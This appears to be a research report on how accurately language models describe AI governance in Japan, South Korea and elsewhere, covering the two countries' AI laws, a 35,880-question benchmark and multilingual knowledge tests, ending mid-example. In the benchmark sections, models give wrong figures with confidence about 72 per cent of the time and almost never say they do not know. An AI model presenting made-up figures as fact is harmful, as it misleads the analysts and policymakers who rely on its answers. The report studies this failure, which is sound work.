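The act does not mention AI that escapes human control, so a chatbot that inferred a Japanese position on this from the text would be guessing. Article 3 lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse, and calls for transparency. The act mentions national security as a reason to develop AI.

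The date also matters when describing Japan's position. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the government was signalling a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, a little over a year before parliament passed a law with no penalties. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has since tried to reframe the debate. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) sets out three "paradigm shifts", including one from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". This is a party proposal, not law, and the English edition states that the Japanese text prevails.

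### The safety institute and the researchers

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It writes guidance but does not regulate. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI systems and another to red-teaming, and it has since tried using language models to compare policy documents. The evaluation guide lists ten things to check, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness, and high-risk and unintended uses. Loss of control is not one of the ten headings.

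Some Japanese researchers go much further. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who leads the non-profit research group Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, has written with colleagues about "post-singularity symbiosis". They start from the possibility that a superintelligent AI will exceed human control and ask how people could prepare to live alongside it, whereas a Western reader might expect them to concentrate on keeping control. Yamakawa's work is evidence that this debate exists in Japan, but not of how many researchers agree with him or whether ministers listen.

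A list of sources for Japan would need separate entries for at least the legislature, the ruling party, the AI Safety Institute and independent researchers. English summaries usually cover only the legislature.

### Do Japanese people welcome robots because of Shinto?

The usual explanation of Japanese attitudes is that Japan's culture makes people more accepting of robots, and now AI, than Westerners are. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits can inhabit natural things and, in some tellings, made objects. Japanese comics also feature many friendly robots, such as Astro Boy, while Hollywood films more often show robots that kill.

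This combines two claims, one about what people think and one about why. Surveys have given the first little support. In 2007 Bartneck and colleagues reported the results of a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, completed by 467 people in seven countries. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype predicts, and American participants were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not representative of any country.

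Two years later, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared staff at a Japanese and an American university in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots. But on tests of unconscious association, both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots. The researchers concluded that something other than attitude probably explains why Japan has so many robots.

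Both studies are old and are about robots, not chatbots. On AI, the government's case for the 2025 act contradicts the stereotype. The Cabinet Office says that Japan lags in developing and using AI, and that "Many citizens are concerned about AI". "Many" is vague, and a ministry that wants a new law has a reason to stress public concern. Still, a population that had embraced AI for religious reasons would be unlikely to lag in using it.

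The second claim, about the cause, is harder to test, but South Korea offers a useful comparison because it has no Shinto tradition. In a survey of 25 countries that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share of any country, compared with 50 per cent of Americans. Shinto cannot explain why so few South Koreans are concerned, and whatever does explain it could also be at work in Japan. To credit Shinto, a researcher would at least have to show that Japanese people who practise Shinto are keener on AI than other Japanese people of the same age and education.

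### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law is called both a "framework act" and a "basic act" in English, which a chatbot could mistake for two laws. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) explains that "framework act" follows official Korean guidelines for translating *gibonbeop* (기본법), while "basic act" is more literal. The law was enacted on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026.

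Park (2026), writing that day for the English-language site KoreaTechDesk, called South Korea the first nation to put a comprehensive AI law into practice, with fines deferred for a one-year grace period. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("The content of Korea's AI Basic Act and its limits within the social security system"), counts Korea as the second place in the world to enact such a law. Both descriptions can be right, because the EU legislated earlier but is not a nation. Park's description of the grace period is less exact, since the government promised *at least* one year.

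The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-impact AI". These are systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and are used in one of ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add other areas by decree.

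A company must determine whether its system is high-impact before offering it to anyone, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for a ruling if it is unsure. In 이 (2026), *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company needs to draw an 'AI map'"), Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, says the practical questions are whether the company can trace and explain the system's decisions, whether the system is biased against a particular group, and whether a person can supervise it properly.

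For generative AI, companies have the separate duties of telling users in advance that a product runs on AI and labeling what it generates. Sounds, images or video that people could mistake for real need a clearer notice. These rules do not apply where the use of AI is obvious or where a company uses a system only for internal work. Another article imposes safety duties on systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. This part of the act is the closest to Western worries about frontier models.

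The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about US$21,000. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or defying corrective orders and inspections. One of the thresholds for having to appoint a representative is worldwide annual revenue of 1 trillion won, according to the US International Trade Administration. For a foreign company of that size, the maximum fine would be 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

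The duties have applied since January 2026, but during the grace period the ministry generally does not investigate or fine companies except in serious cases. A model would therefore be wrong to answer that the law is not yet in force or that companies now face regular fines. By December 2026, the promised minimum grace period of one year had only weeks left.

The act's text has also changed since most English summaries appeared. Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists two sets of amendments, from October 2025 and 20 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that some of the January changes took effect with the act and the rest on 21 July. The July changes mostly promote AI. They set up a scheme to help public bodies choose AI products, and the draft decree added jobseekers, farmers, fishers, and women returning to work to the "AI-vulnerable" groups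 that policymakers must consult.

### The argument inside South Korea

Before the act took effect, the main complaint was that companies were not ready. Financial News (2026) reported a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance in which 98 per cent of Korean AI startups had no practical system for complying. The government replied that clear rules would make investment easier.

Eight months later, many companies still found the rules unclear. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act"), reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact. Invisible watermarks were one source of confusion. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI output with data that only a machine can read, but the company must also tell the user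 at least once, in words or speech, that AI made it. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants parliament or a binding decree to define "significant impact" because reasonable people can read the phrase differently.

AI that a company uses only in-house has drawn two opposite complaints. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* ("Regulating even in-house AI?") (박, 2026) reports that in October the country's main business federation asked for 19 changes to the act and objected that in-house AI faces the same rules as services for customers. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won worried that in-house AI might escape the rules altogether. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI go?") (김, 2026) gives Kang's example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank could argue that the act does not cover it because it provides customers with loans, not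 AI. Applicants might then never learn that software had assessed them, and would not know to challenge the result.

Kang said that the wording leaves room for the bank's argument, not that the argument was correct. A clearer text could satisfy both Kang and the federation, but they would want it to say different things. A chatbot that reported only that "Korean experts find the law unclear" would hide this disagreement.

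Civic groups have a more basic objection, which is that the Korean act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever", in the words of Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network. Oh contrasts it with the EU's rules, which ban some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* quotes Oh and also reports criticism of the delayed fines.

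Members of South Korea's parliament proposed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, "From managing high-risk AI to relaxing labels"). One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from the Democratic Party, would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Any source key on Korean views of severe AI risk should include these two bills, although neither was law in August. Other bills would relax the labelling rules, protect children or cover AI that assigns work to employees.

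The executive has been more interested in promoting AI. In October the cabinet approved an amendment to open up more training data from government projects, according to 김 (2026) in *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the act and other existing laws before they write new ones. The exception is defence and security, which the act does not cover and which will get a separate law, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

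### Is the Korean act a copy of the EU's?

Both laws single out sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, require labels on AI-generated content, and provide for an assessment of the effects on people's rights, but their provisions differ a good deal. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that the laws share tiers and transparency rules, and that the Korean approach is simpler.

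| Provision | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Several, including emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| Strictest permitted category | High-impact AI, in force since January 2026 | High-risk AI; rules for hiring and credit delayed to December 2027 |
| Duties by role | Largely the same for developers and for companies that build on their models | Different for each type of participant |
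| Maximum fine | 30 million won | 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Promotion of industry | A large part of the same act | Mostly outside the act |

The rows on roles and fines follow IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, a comparison by a Korean law professor. The fines differ the most. The company with a turnover of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 70 billion won in the EU, more than 2,000 times the Korean maximum.

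The contents page of the Korean act also shows that much of it has no counterpart in a purely regulatory law. Its chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles, on subjects such as startups, data centres and help for small firms. Only six articles, 31 to 36, deal directly with transparency, safety, high-impact AI and domestic representatives. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) describes the combination of strategy, promotion and regulation in one statute as the law's distinctive feature and a source of its faults. 양 describes the act as a mixture of the European and American models that leans towards promoting industry, which fits the text better than "copy" does.

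The dates also fit the claim poorly. Korea legislated after the EU and clearly learned from it, but Korean companies have had duties for high-impact AI since January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules for hiring and credit systems are due to apply. The two laws may also become more alike. One of the summer's bills would give developers and service providers separate labelling duties, and another would add the management of workers to Korea's high-impact list, as the EU's act already does in its own list.

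### Can a model reproduce public opinion?

A chatbot can report the results of an existing survey, in which case the survey's source and date matter. It can also simulate a survey by answering as if it were a resident of Japan or South Korea. Some researchers hope to use simulated respondents where real surveys are slow or expensive. A chatbot may do something similar without saying so when a user asks what Koreans think and it has no survey to draw on.

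To test a simulation, researchers put a real survey question to the model many times, or read off the probability it gives to each option, and compare the result with the real answers. One simple measure is total variation distance. For each option, take the difference between the real share and the model's share, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

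Here p is the real share of each answer and q is the model's. A distance of 0 means the two match exactly, and 1 means they do not overlap at all.

Take an invented question: "Will AI do more good than harm in your country?"

| Answer | Real respondents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More good | 30% | 10% |
| About equal | 50% | 85% |
| More harm | 20% | 5% |

The model gets the most common answer right, so it would score full marks on a test that checked only this. Its distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.35 + 0.15), or 0.35, so 35 per cent of its answers would have to move to another option to match the survey. Only 15 per cent of simulated respondents take a side, compared with half of the public in the survey, and the share who expect harm falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. An analyst relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that the country had no real argument about AI.

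A second model that answered 45/40/15 would get the most common answer wrong, but its distance would be only 0.15, and it would represent the disagreement much better. Which model is better depends on the question, and a study that reports only one of the two measures can mislead readers.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made this kind of comparison in 2023, using a related measure and questions from two large international surveys. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers. The model is now very old, so the method and the warning about stereotypes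 apply to current models better than the scores do.

In 2025 Cao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training models directly on the distribution of survey answers in each country. Their models did much better than models without this training, even for countries and a survey that were not in the training data. But even the best ones were still inaccurate, especially on new questions. New questions come up all the time in AI policy, and an older survey can't include opinions about a law passed last year.

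Neither study was designed to test attitudes to AI in Japan or South Korea. The closest evidence for the two countries is still Attia and Chudziak's test on party manifestos, but a model's performance on manifestos may not match its performance on public opinion. For now, an analyst should ask a chatbot for the name and date of a real survey and the share of people who gave each answer, then check them. If the chatbot can't name a survey, its percentages should not go into a report.

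### Countries that English readers meet through international bodies

For many countries, someone reading in English will find a statement from a regional or international body before anything by a national author. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes one such statement, the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024. The Union has 55 members, about 13 of which had their own strategies or draft policies a year later. The strategy sorts risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values, including electronic waste, data centres' use of water and the loss of indigenous knowledge. A chatbot that sorted these into the EU's risk tiers instead would lose much of what is African about them. The strategy also doesn't show what each member thinks, so a claim about what "Africa believes" is even less reliable than one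 about what "China believes". For example, the strategy doesn't bind Nigeria or Kenya. The main Nigerian bill that the paper discusses has no provisions on sustainability, and Kenya's bill would set up a professional society and license the technology.

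## A test of 35,880 questions about national AI governance

Only one large test of language models appears to deal with national AI governance itself. In June 2026 Jason Hung, of the non-profit Internet Society, reported how accurately four models recalled figures such as a country's AI patents, the number of AI laws it had passed and the computing power behind its AI models. The four models gave a figure almost every time, but about seven in ten answers were more than 10 per cent off. They did better on poorer countries than on richer ones, which probably has more to do with the questions than with what the models know.

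### The hackathon study

The benchmark grew out of a two-day hackathon. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) put 1,704 questions to one small model, Meta's Llama-3 8B. Each question covered one of eight statistics, such as private investment in AI or patents granted, for one of 213 countries and territories in 2025.

Only 11.4 per cent of the model's replies contained a number or fact. Another 44.0 per cent were admissions of ignorance, and 43.8 per cent were general remarks without a figure. Most of the rest were objections to the question, for example because "Afghanistan is a country, not a computing entity".

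Hung concluded that the model had a knowledge gap that disadvantaged poorer countries. Of the 30 countries and territories with the most refusals, ten were in sub-Saharan Africa and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean. But nobody checked whether the model's figures were right, so the test showed a gap only in how often it answered. The 20 places for which it gave the most figures also fit the conclusion poorly, since they included Anguilla, Laos and Madagascar but not the United States or China. Angola was on both lists, which can happen when there are only eight questions per country.

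Reviewers found three flaws. The questions concerned a year that came after the model's training had ended, so "I don't know" was the right answer for every country. The scoring had only three categories, and the test covered only one model, a small one, with nothing to compare it with.

### How the June benchmark works

For the new test, Hung chose four models. Two are from Western developers, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 from France's Mistral AI, and two are Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3-0324. All four are open-weight, so other researchers can repeat the test on the same models. The questions cover six years between 2010 and 2023, all before the models' training cutoffs.

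The correct answers come from the Global AI Dataset v2, which Hung compiled from 11 sources and published in January 2026. It has 24,453 indicators for 227 countries and territories. The benchmark uses 18 of these indicators, sorted into eight themes taken from a conference on responsible AI. The theme names are much broader than the indicators.

| Theme | What the models had to recall |
|---|---|
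| Transparency | AI publications, their citation impact, and AI patents |
| Fairness | Women's share of computer science degrees and of doctorates |
| Adoption | A digital government index, two scores for online learners' skills, and the share of firms that analyse big data |
| Regulation | Whether the country had a national AI strategy, and how many AI laws it passed |
| Accountability | Mentions of AI in parliament |
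| Safety | Computing power used to train AI models, and the models' parameter counts |
| Security | Share of firms with security breaches, overall and in the information and communication sector |
| Ethics | Share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and share whom these products make nervous |

Coverage varies by indicator. The digital government index covers 198 countries, while the figures on doctorates cover only 16. Together, the indicators have about 2,990 values, each for one country in one year.

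Hung asked for each value in three ways. The first version named the source, indicator, country and year, and asked directly for "a specific numeric value" if the model had one. The second asked how the country compared with its regional average, and the third put the question inside a short description of a policy analysis. Across four models, this came to 35,880 questions. The models answered from memory, without documents or web search.

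A program then sorted the replies into five classes. Suppose a country published 200 AI papers in 2016. An answer of 185 would count as verified accuracy, because it is within 10 per cent of the true value. An answer of 250 would be confident fabrication. "I don't have that figure" would be an honest refusal, and "relatively few" would be qualitative hedging. Giving the figure for another country, year or indicator would be misattribution.

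If 20 per cent of a country's firms analyse big data and the model answers 23 per cent, the test counts the answer as fabrication, although most readers would call it a fair estimate. The program also checks any reply containing a figure against the true value, so a hedged reply such as "roughly 250, but I'm not certain" would probably count as confident too. Hung mentions checking a 5 per cent sample of the classifications by hand but gives no error rate.

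### What the models got right and wrong

Across all questions, 27.4 per cent of the replies were within 10 per cent of the true value and 71.8 per cent counted as fabrication. The choice of model mattered more than any other factor Hung measured.

| Model | Counted as fabrication | Accurate, Global North | Accurate, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.2% | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 67.3% | 25.1% | 37.2% |
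| Qwen3-235B | 73.5% | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.1% | 11.0% | 15.9% |

The best and worst models are both Western, and the two Chinese models fall in between. On average, the Western models fabricated 73 per cent of the time and the Chinese models 70 per cent, but the difference disappeared once Hung controlled for region, year and theme. The Chinese models' advantage on the Global South was slightly larger, at 12 percentage points compared with 10 for the Western models, but this could easily be chance. With only two models in each group, the test could hardly have separated the effect of a developer's country from the effect of the individual developer.

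Accuracy was lowest on the safety theme, at 1.8 per cent. Llama got none of its 342 safety answers right and Qwen3 got one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a correct answer had to give, to within 10 per cent, the total computing power behind all the models that the research group Epoch AI had listed for a country in a given year. Few people could do that without looking it up. Accuracy was highest on regulation, at 42.2 per cent, where one of the two indicators needs only a yes or a no.

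Fabrication also varied with the wording, falling from 75.9 per cent for direct questions to 72.4 per cent for those with a policy context and 67.0 per cent for comparisons with the region. Hung suggests that analysts could put their questions in comparative form. The lower rate for comparisons agrees with Attia and Chudziak's finding that models are better at ranking parties than at estimating how much each one cares about an issue. But the scoring may have contributed to that lower rate. A comparative answer often contains two figures, the country's and the region's, and if the program accepted either one, the model had two chances to be right.

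Hung set the models to give their most likely answer every time and repeated 5 per cent of the questions. Even so, the second reply fell into the same class as the first in only 90.1 per cent of cases overall and 83.8 per cent for DeepSeek.

### The missing "I don't know"

The four models admitted ignorance in less than 0.1 per cent of their replies, or fewer than 36 of 35,880. For anyone who relies on a chatbot, this is a worse problem than the error rate, because wrong figures look just like right ones.

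Hung infers that large modern models almost never decline a factual question, unlike smaller ones such as Llama-3 8B, which answered that it did not know 44 per cent of the time in an earlier study. But the two studies differed in their questions as well as in model size. The small model was asked about a year its training data could not have covered, while the large ones were asked about the past and for a specific number.

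Results from other tests do not support such a general claim. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers that are not correct

The second figure includes partial answers and refusals. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent. When it does not have the right answer, it nearly always holds back rather than give a wrong one. By the same formula, the four models in the governance benchmark would have a rate of about 99 per cent. The questions and models are different, so the two rates do not measure progress, but they show that a model can be trained and prompted to admit ignorance.

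An analyst can at least tell the chatbot that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, but that may not be enough. All the models in Attia and Chudziak's test had that instruction, and one still never answered "I don't know."

### Why did poorer countries score better?

In the June benchmark, all four models did better on questions about the Global South than on those about the Global North. Accuracy was 35.1 per cent for Africa, 30.2 for the Americas, 28.1 for Asia, 24.4 for Europe and 23.5 for Oceania. Most research on the subject finds instead that models are less accurate about poorer countries, because less of their training text is about those countries.

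Hung does not claim that the models know more about Africa and gives two other explanations. The first is that the 10 per cent margin of error allowed for an accurate answer favours small values. In the paper's example, a model's answer of 40 AI papers for a poor country counts as accurate when the true number is 44, but the same model's answer of 12,000 for the United States counts as fabrication when the true number is 15,000.

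The example does not show this, because the first answer is 9 per cent too low and the second is 20 per cent too low. The margin is proportional, so it works the same way for 44 as for 15,000. If the percentage errors were swapped, the answer for the United States would be 13,650 and would pass, and the answer for the poor country would be 35 and would fail.

Very small whole numbers are different because there are so few to choose from. Suppose a model knows only that the answer is between half and double the true value, and picks a whole number in that range at random.

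| True value | Range of guesses | Answers that count as accurate | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 to 20 | 9 to 11 | 19% |
| 44 | 22 to 88 | 40 to 48 | 13% |
| 15,000 | 7,500 to 30,000 | 13,500 to 16,500 | 13% |

The model has equally little information about every row. It is as likely to answer correctly when the true value is 44 as when it is 15,000, but much more likely when the value is 1 or 2. Small countries have more of these low values, for instance in the patent figures for 2010. Accuracy was highest for 2010, at 30.7 per cent, which is consistent with small counts being easier to guess.

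Zeros are easier still, and the indicator for the number of AI laws probably has many of them. Its data come from Stanford University's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 28 laws passed in 2023, in 15 countries, none of them African. The benchmark covers 124 countries on this indicator. If it uses the same counts, at least 109 of the correct answers are zero, and a program that always answered "zero" would be right at least 88 per cent of the time overall and every time for African countries.

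The models may have done worse than such a program even on the regulation theme as a whole, where they looked best. The theme has at most 194 values, 124 for laws and up to 70 for strategies. A program that answered "zero" to every question about laws would score at least 56 per cent on the theme, even if it got every question about strategies wrong. The best model, Mistral, scored 54.2 per cent.

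This indicator supplies only about 4 per cent of the values, so it cannot explain the whole regional gap. Small counts of patents and publications would have to account for much of the rest. Hung could settle this by reporting accuracy separately for zeros, values under ten and all other values.

The second explanation is that the figures on computing power, which the models nearly always got wrong, exist mainly for rich countries. This is true but can explain little of the gap, because the safety theme, which includes these figures, has only 114 of the 2,990 values. Judging from the published averages, about 1,300 values belong to the Global North, and the models got about 21 per cent of them right. Even if all 114 safety values belonged to the Global North, leaving them out would raise its score to only about 23 per cent, still far below the 32 per cent for the Global South.

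The usual pattern also appears when models are asked the same questions about every country. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. They also measured errors in proportion to the true value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The error had little to do with a country's population or the size of its economy, which is further evidence that a proportional measure does not by itself favour small values. The models date from 2023, but this point about method still holds.

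Newer models show the same gap. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asks the same 100 questions about national statistics, mostly on population and health, for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, one of the five languages tested, eight models, including Mistral Large 3 and a version of Qwen3-235B, averaged 20 per cent on Nigeria, 49 per cent on Britain and 50 per cent on the United States. The best of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, got no more than 29 per cent right on Nigeria. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, also found the lowest scores on Africa and Asia, for every model family and size.

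The June benchmark's dataset probably contains more easy answers for Kenya than for Germany, so the higher scores for Kenya don't show that chatbots are more reliable on questions about Kenya.

### What the test can say about positions

None of the 18 indicators records what a government or an expert thinks about AI risk. A model could correctly state the training compute of every Chinese laboratory and still fail to mention that Framework 2.0 discusses loss of control. The two survey questions in the ethics theme come closest to measuring opinions, but they supply only 69 of the values, all from 2023. They also test whether the model can reproduce a published percentage, not whether it can describe what people worry about.

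A model may answer a question about regulation correctly while knowing little about policy. Stanford's count for 2023 includes three South Korean laws that mention AI. A model that answered "three" would be right, but might know nothing about the AI Basic Act or the arguments over it. China is not among the 15 countries in that count, although Stanford HAI's timeline for the same year lists Chinese rules on deepfakes and generative AI. The count covers bills passed into law, while China's internet regulator issued rules of its own. If the benchmark includes China on this indicator, a model would score a point for answering "zero", which would badly mislead the analyst.

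A model can do badly on a country's statistics and still know its politics. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, it answered 26 per cent of the questions on statistics correctly and 98 per cent of those on politics. They suspect the gap exists because official statistics sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. Governments usually state their positions in prose, so there is some reason to hope that models know them. But the political questions covered well-known facts, such as who leads a country, and a ministry's view of open-weight models is much more obscure.

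Given the benchmark's results, an analyst should assume that a figure a chatbot gives from memory, such as the number of AI patents Japan has or the computing power China has used, is wrong until a primary source confirms it. Each wrong figure also lowers the precision of the whole answer, even if the account of policy around it is sound.

Web search would probably remove many of these errors. When Moayeri and colleagues gave one model access to the internet, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between rich and poor countries shrank from 0.15 to 0.02. This result comes from only one old model, but statistics are easy to find by search because a single table often has the answer. Search may help less with a country's position on AI risk, which may be spread over several speeches and documents in another language.

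The five classes would be useful in a test of positions too. In the invented answer about China and loss of control, crediting Xi with the state security minister's words would be a misattribution, and the law that does not exist would be a fabrication. The two out-of-date claims would need a sixth class, because they were once true. A program could not sort the claims with a 10 per cent rule, since a sentence about policy has no margin of error. Someone who reads Chinese would have to check each claim against the source key.

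## Local facts and Chinese law asked in different languages

An analyst who suspects that a chatbot's answers about China lean on English sources can try asking in Chinese. Several studies have tested this with exam questions, historical facts and law, but not with accounts of AI policy. Their results conflict, partly because the models differ and partly because the test questions came from different sources.

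### What a translated test measures

The easiest way to test a model in Korean is to translate an English test. Researchers have done this in dozens of languages with MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. The translated questions keep their original subjects, so a model could do well on such a test in Korean and still know little about Korea. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, found that one popular translated set had questions about the American television series *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty* but none about Bollywood.

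*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on a translated MMLU and on tests that people had written in Nordic and Baltic languages. On the paper's scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement reached 0.89 where the local test covered ordinary school subjects, but only 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. The translated score did not significantly improve predictions of how a model would do on the Swedish questions once its size and command of the language were taken into account.

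The Swedish set was also the only one with open answers instead of multiple choice, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a question about what a Korean ministry thinks of AI agents is more like the Swedish questions than like school physics.

### MultiLoKo: questions from local sources

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) started from local material. For each of 31 languages, the researchers took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2021 and selected random passages of about 3,000 characters. Annotators rated each topic from 1, for something specific to the language (such as a singer unknown outside Sweden), to 5, for something famous everywhere (such as YouTube). The researchers dropped topics rated above 3.

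Native speakers then wrote questions with one short correct answer. Other reviewers checked the wording, and two more people answered each question so the researchers could remove any with a wrong or ambiguous answer. This left 500 locally sourced questions in each language, or 15,500 in all.

Human translators put the 30 non-English sets into English and the English set into the other 30 languages. Google Translate did the same, for comparison. Researchers can therefore ask a model a question from the Korean set in either Korean or English, and a question from the English set in Korean.

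Suppose a model gets 35 per cent right on the Korean questions in Korean, 30 per cent on the same questions in English, and 45 per cent on the English-sourced questions in Korean. The "mother tongue effect" is 35 − 30, or 5 points, in favour of asking in Korean. The "locality effect" compares 35 with 45, and here a translated test would overstate the model's knowledge of Korean matters by 10 points. (The paper contradicts itself on which direction of the locality effect counts as positive, so only the sizes are safe to use.)

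Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. The best three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each answered about 34 per cent of questions correctly on average. GPT-4o scored 48.8 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

For most languages, the models did better on local questions in the local language than in English. The average advantage was 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-4o. But the gap varied widely, and for Gemini it ranged from 16 points in favour of the local language to 10 points in favour of English. Hindi was a clear exception, with higher scores in English. Even the best models answered correctly in both languages on only 46 per cent of the questions they got right in at least one.

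Some of the local advantage may come from the scoring. An answer had to match a reference answer word for word after some cleanup, and chat models often broke the required format, especially in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the format so poorly that the researchers left it out of the comparisons between languages. But formatting can't explain the whole effect, because the Llama version with the largest advantage was a base model, one without chat training, and base models mostly kept to the format.

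Locally sourced and translated questions gave similar average scores and ranked the models in the same order, but in individual languages the scores differed by as much as 22 points. A company could therefore use a translated test to choose between models, but not to find out how much a model knows about Korea. Every model also averaged lower on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, so an analyst who uses a translation tool to put a question into Korean may get a worse answer.

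Newer models score much higher on part of this benchmark. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports 65.2 per cent for GPT-5 and 60.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on the English-sourced questions, so these scores are weak evidence of local knowledge.

### XNationQA: an advantage for English

Tanwar and colleagues found nearly the opposite with their own test, XNationQA. It covers 1,760 facts about Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and Britain. The facts are the years of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of national parks and World Heritage sites. Each fact has four differently worded multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, 49,280 in total.

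The eight models were Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Bloomz, Aya and GPT-4, all now old. They usually did best in English, often even compared with the main language of the country in question. Across all nine countries, GPT-4 placed 97 per cent of national parks correctly in English, 75 per cent in Japanese and 60 per cent in Chinese. The models often did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain. They had learned the facts but could not reliably recall them when asked in Chinese, Hindi or Japanese.

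The source of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement with MultiLoKo. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia, so every fact was one that English speakers had already written down. They then translated the English questions into the other languages with Google Translate and GPT-4. Each benchmark tends to favour the language in which its questions were first written.

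Questions about AI policy can resemble either benchmark. China's AI Safety Governance Framework has an official English version and plenty of English commentary, so an English prompt about it may work well. The complaints that South Korean companies sent to their ministry's help desk, however, appear mostly in Korean news.

### A worked example of transfer

XNationQA has two measures of whether a model knows the same facts in two languages, which its accuracy in each language does not show. Suppose a model answers four questions about each of four Japanese leaders, first in English and then in Japanese.

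| Leader | Right in English | Right in Japanese | Lower score ÷ higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The model counts as knowing a fact in a language if it gets at least three of the four questions right.

total coverage = facts known in every language ÷ facts known in at least one

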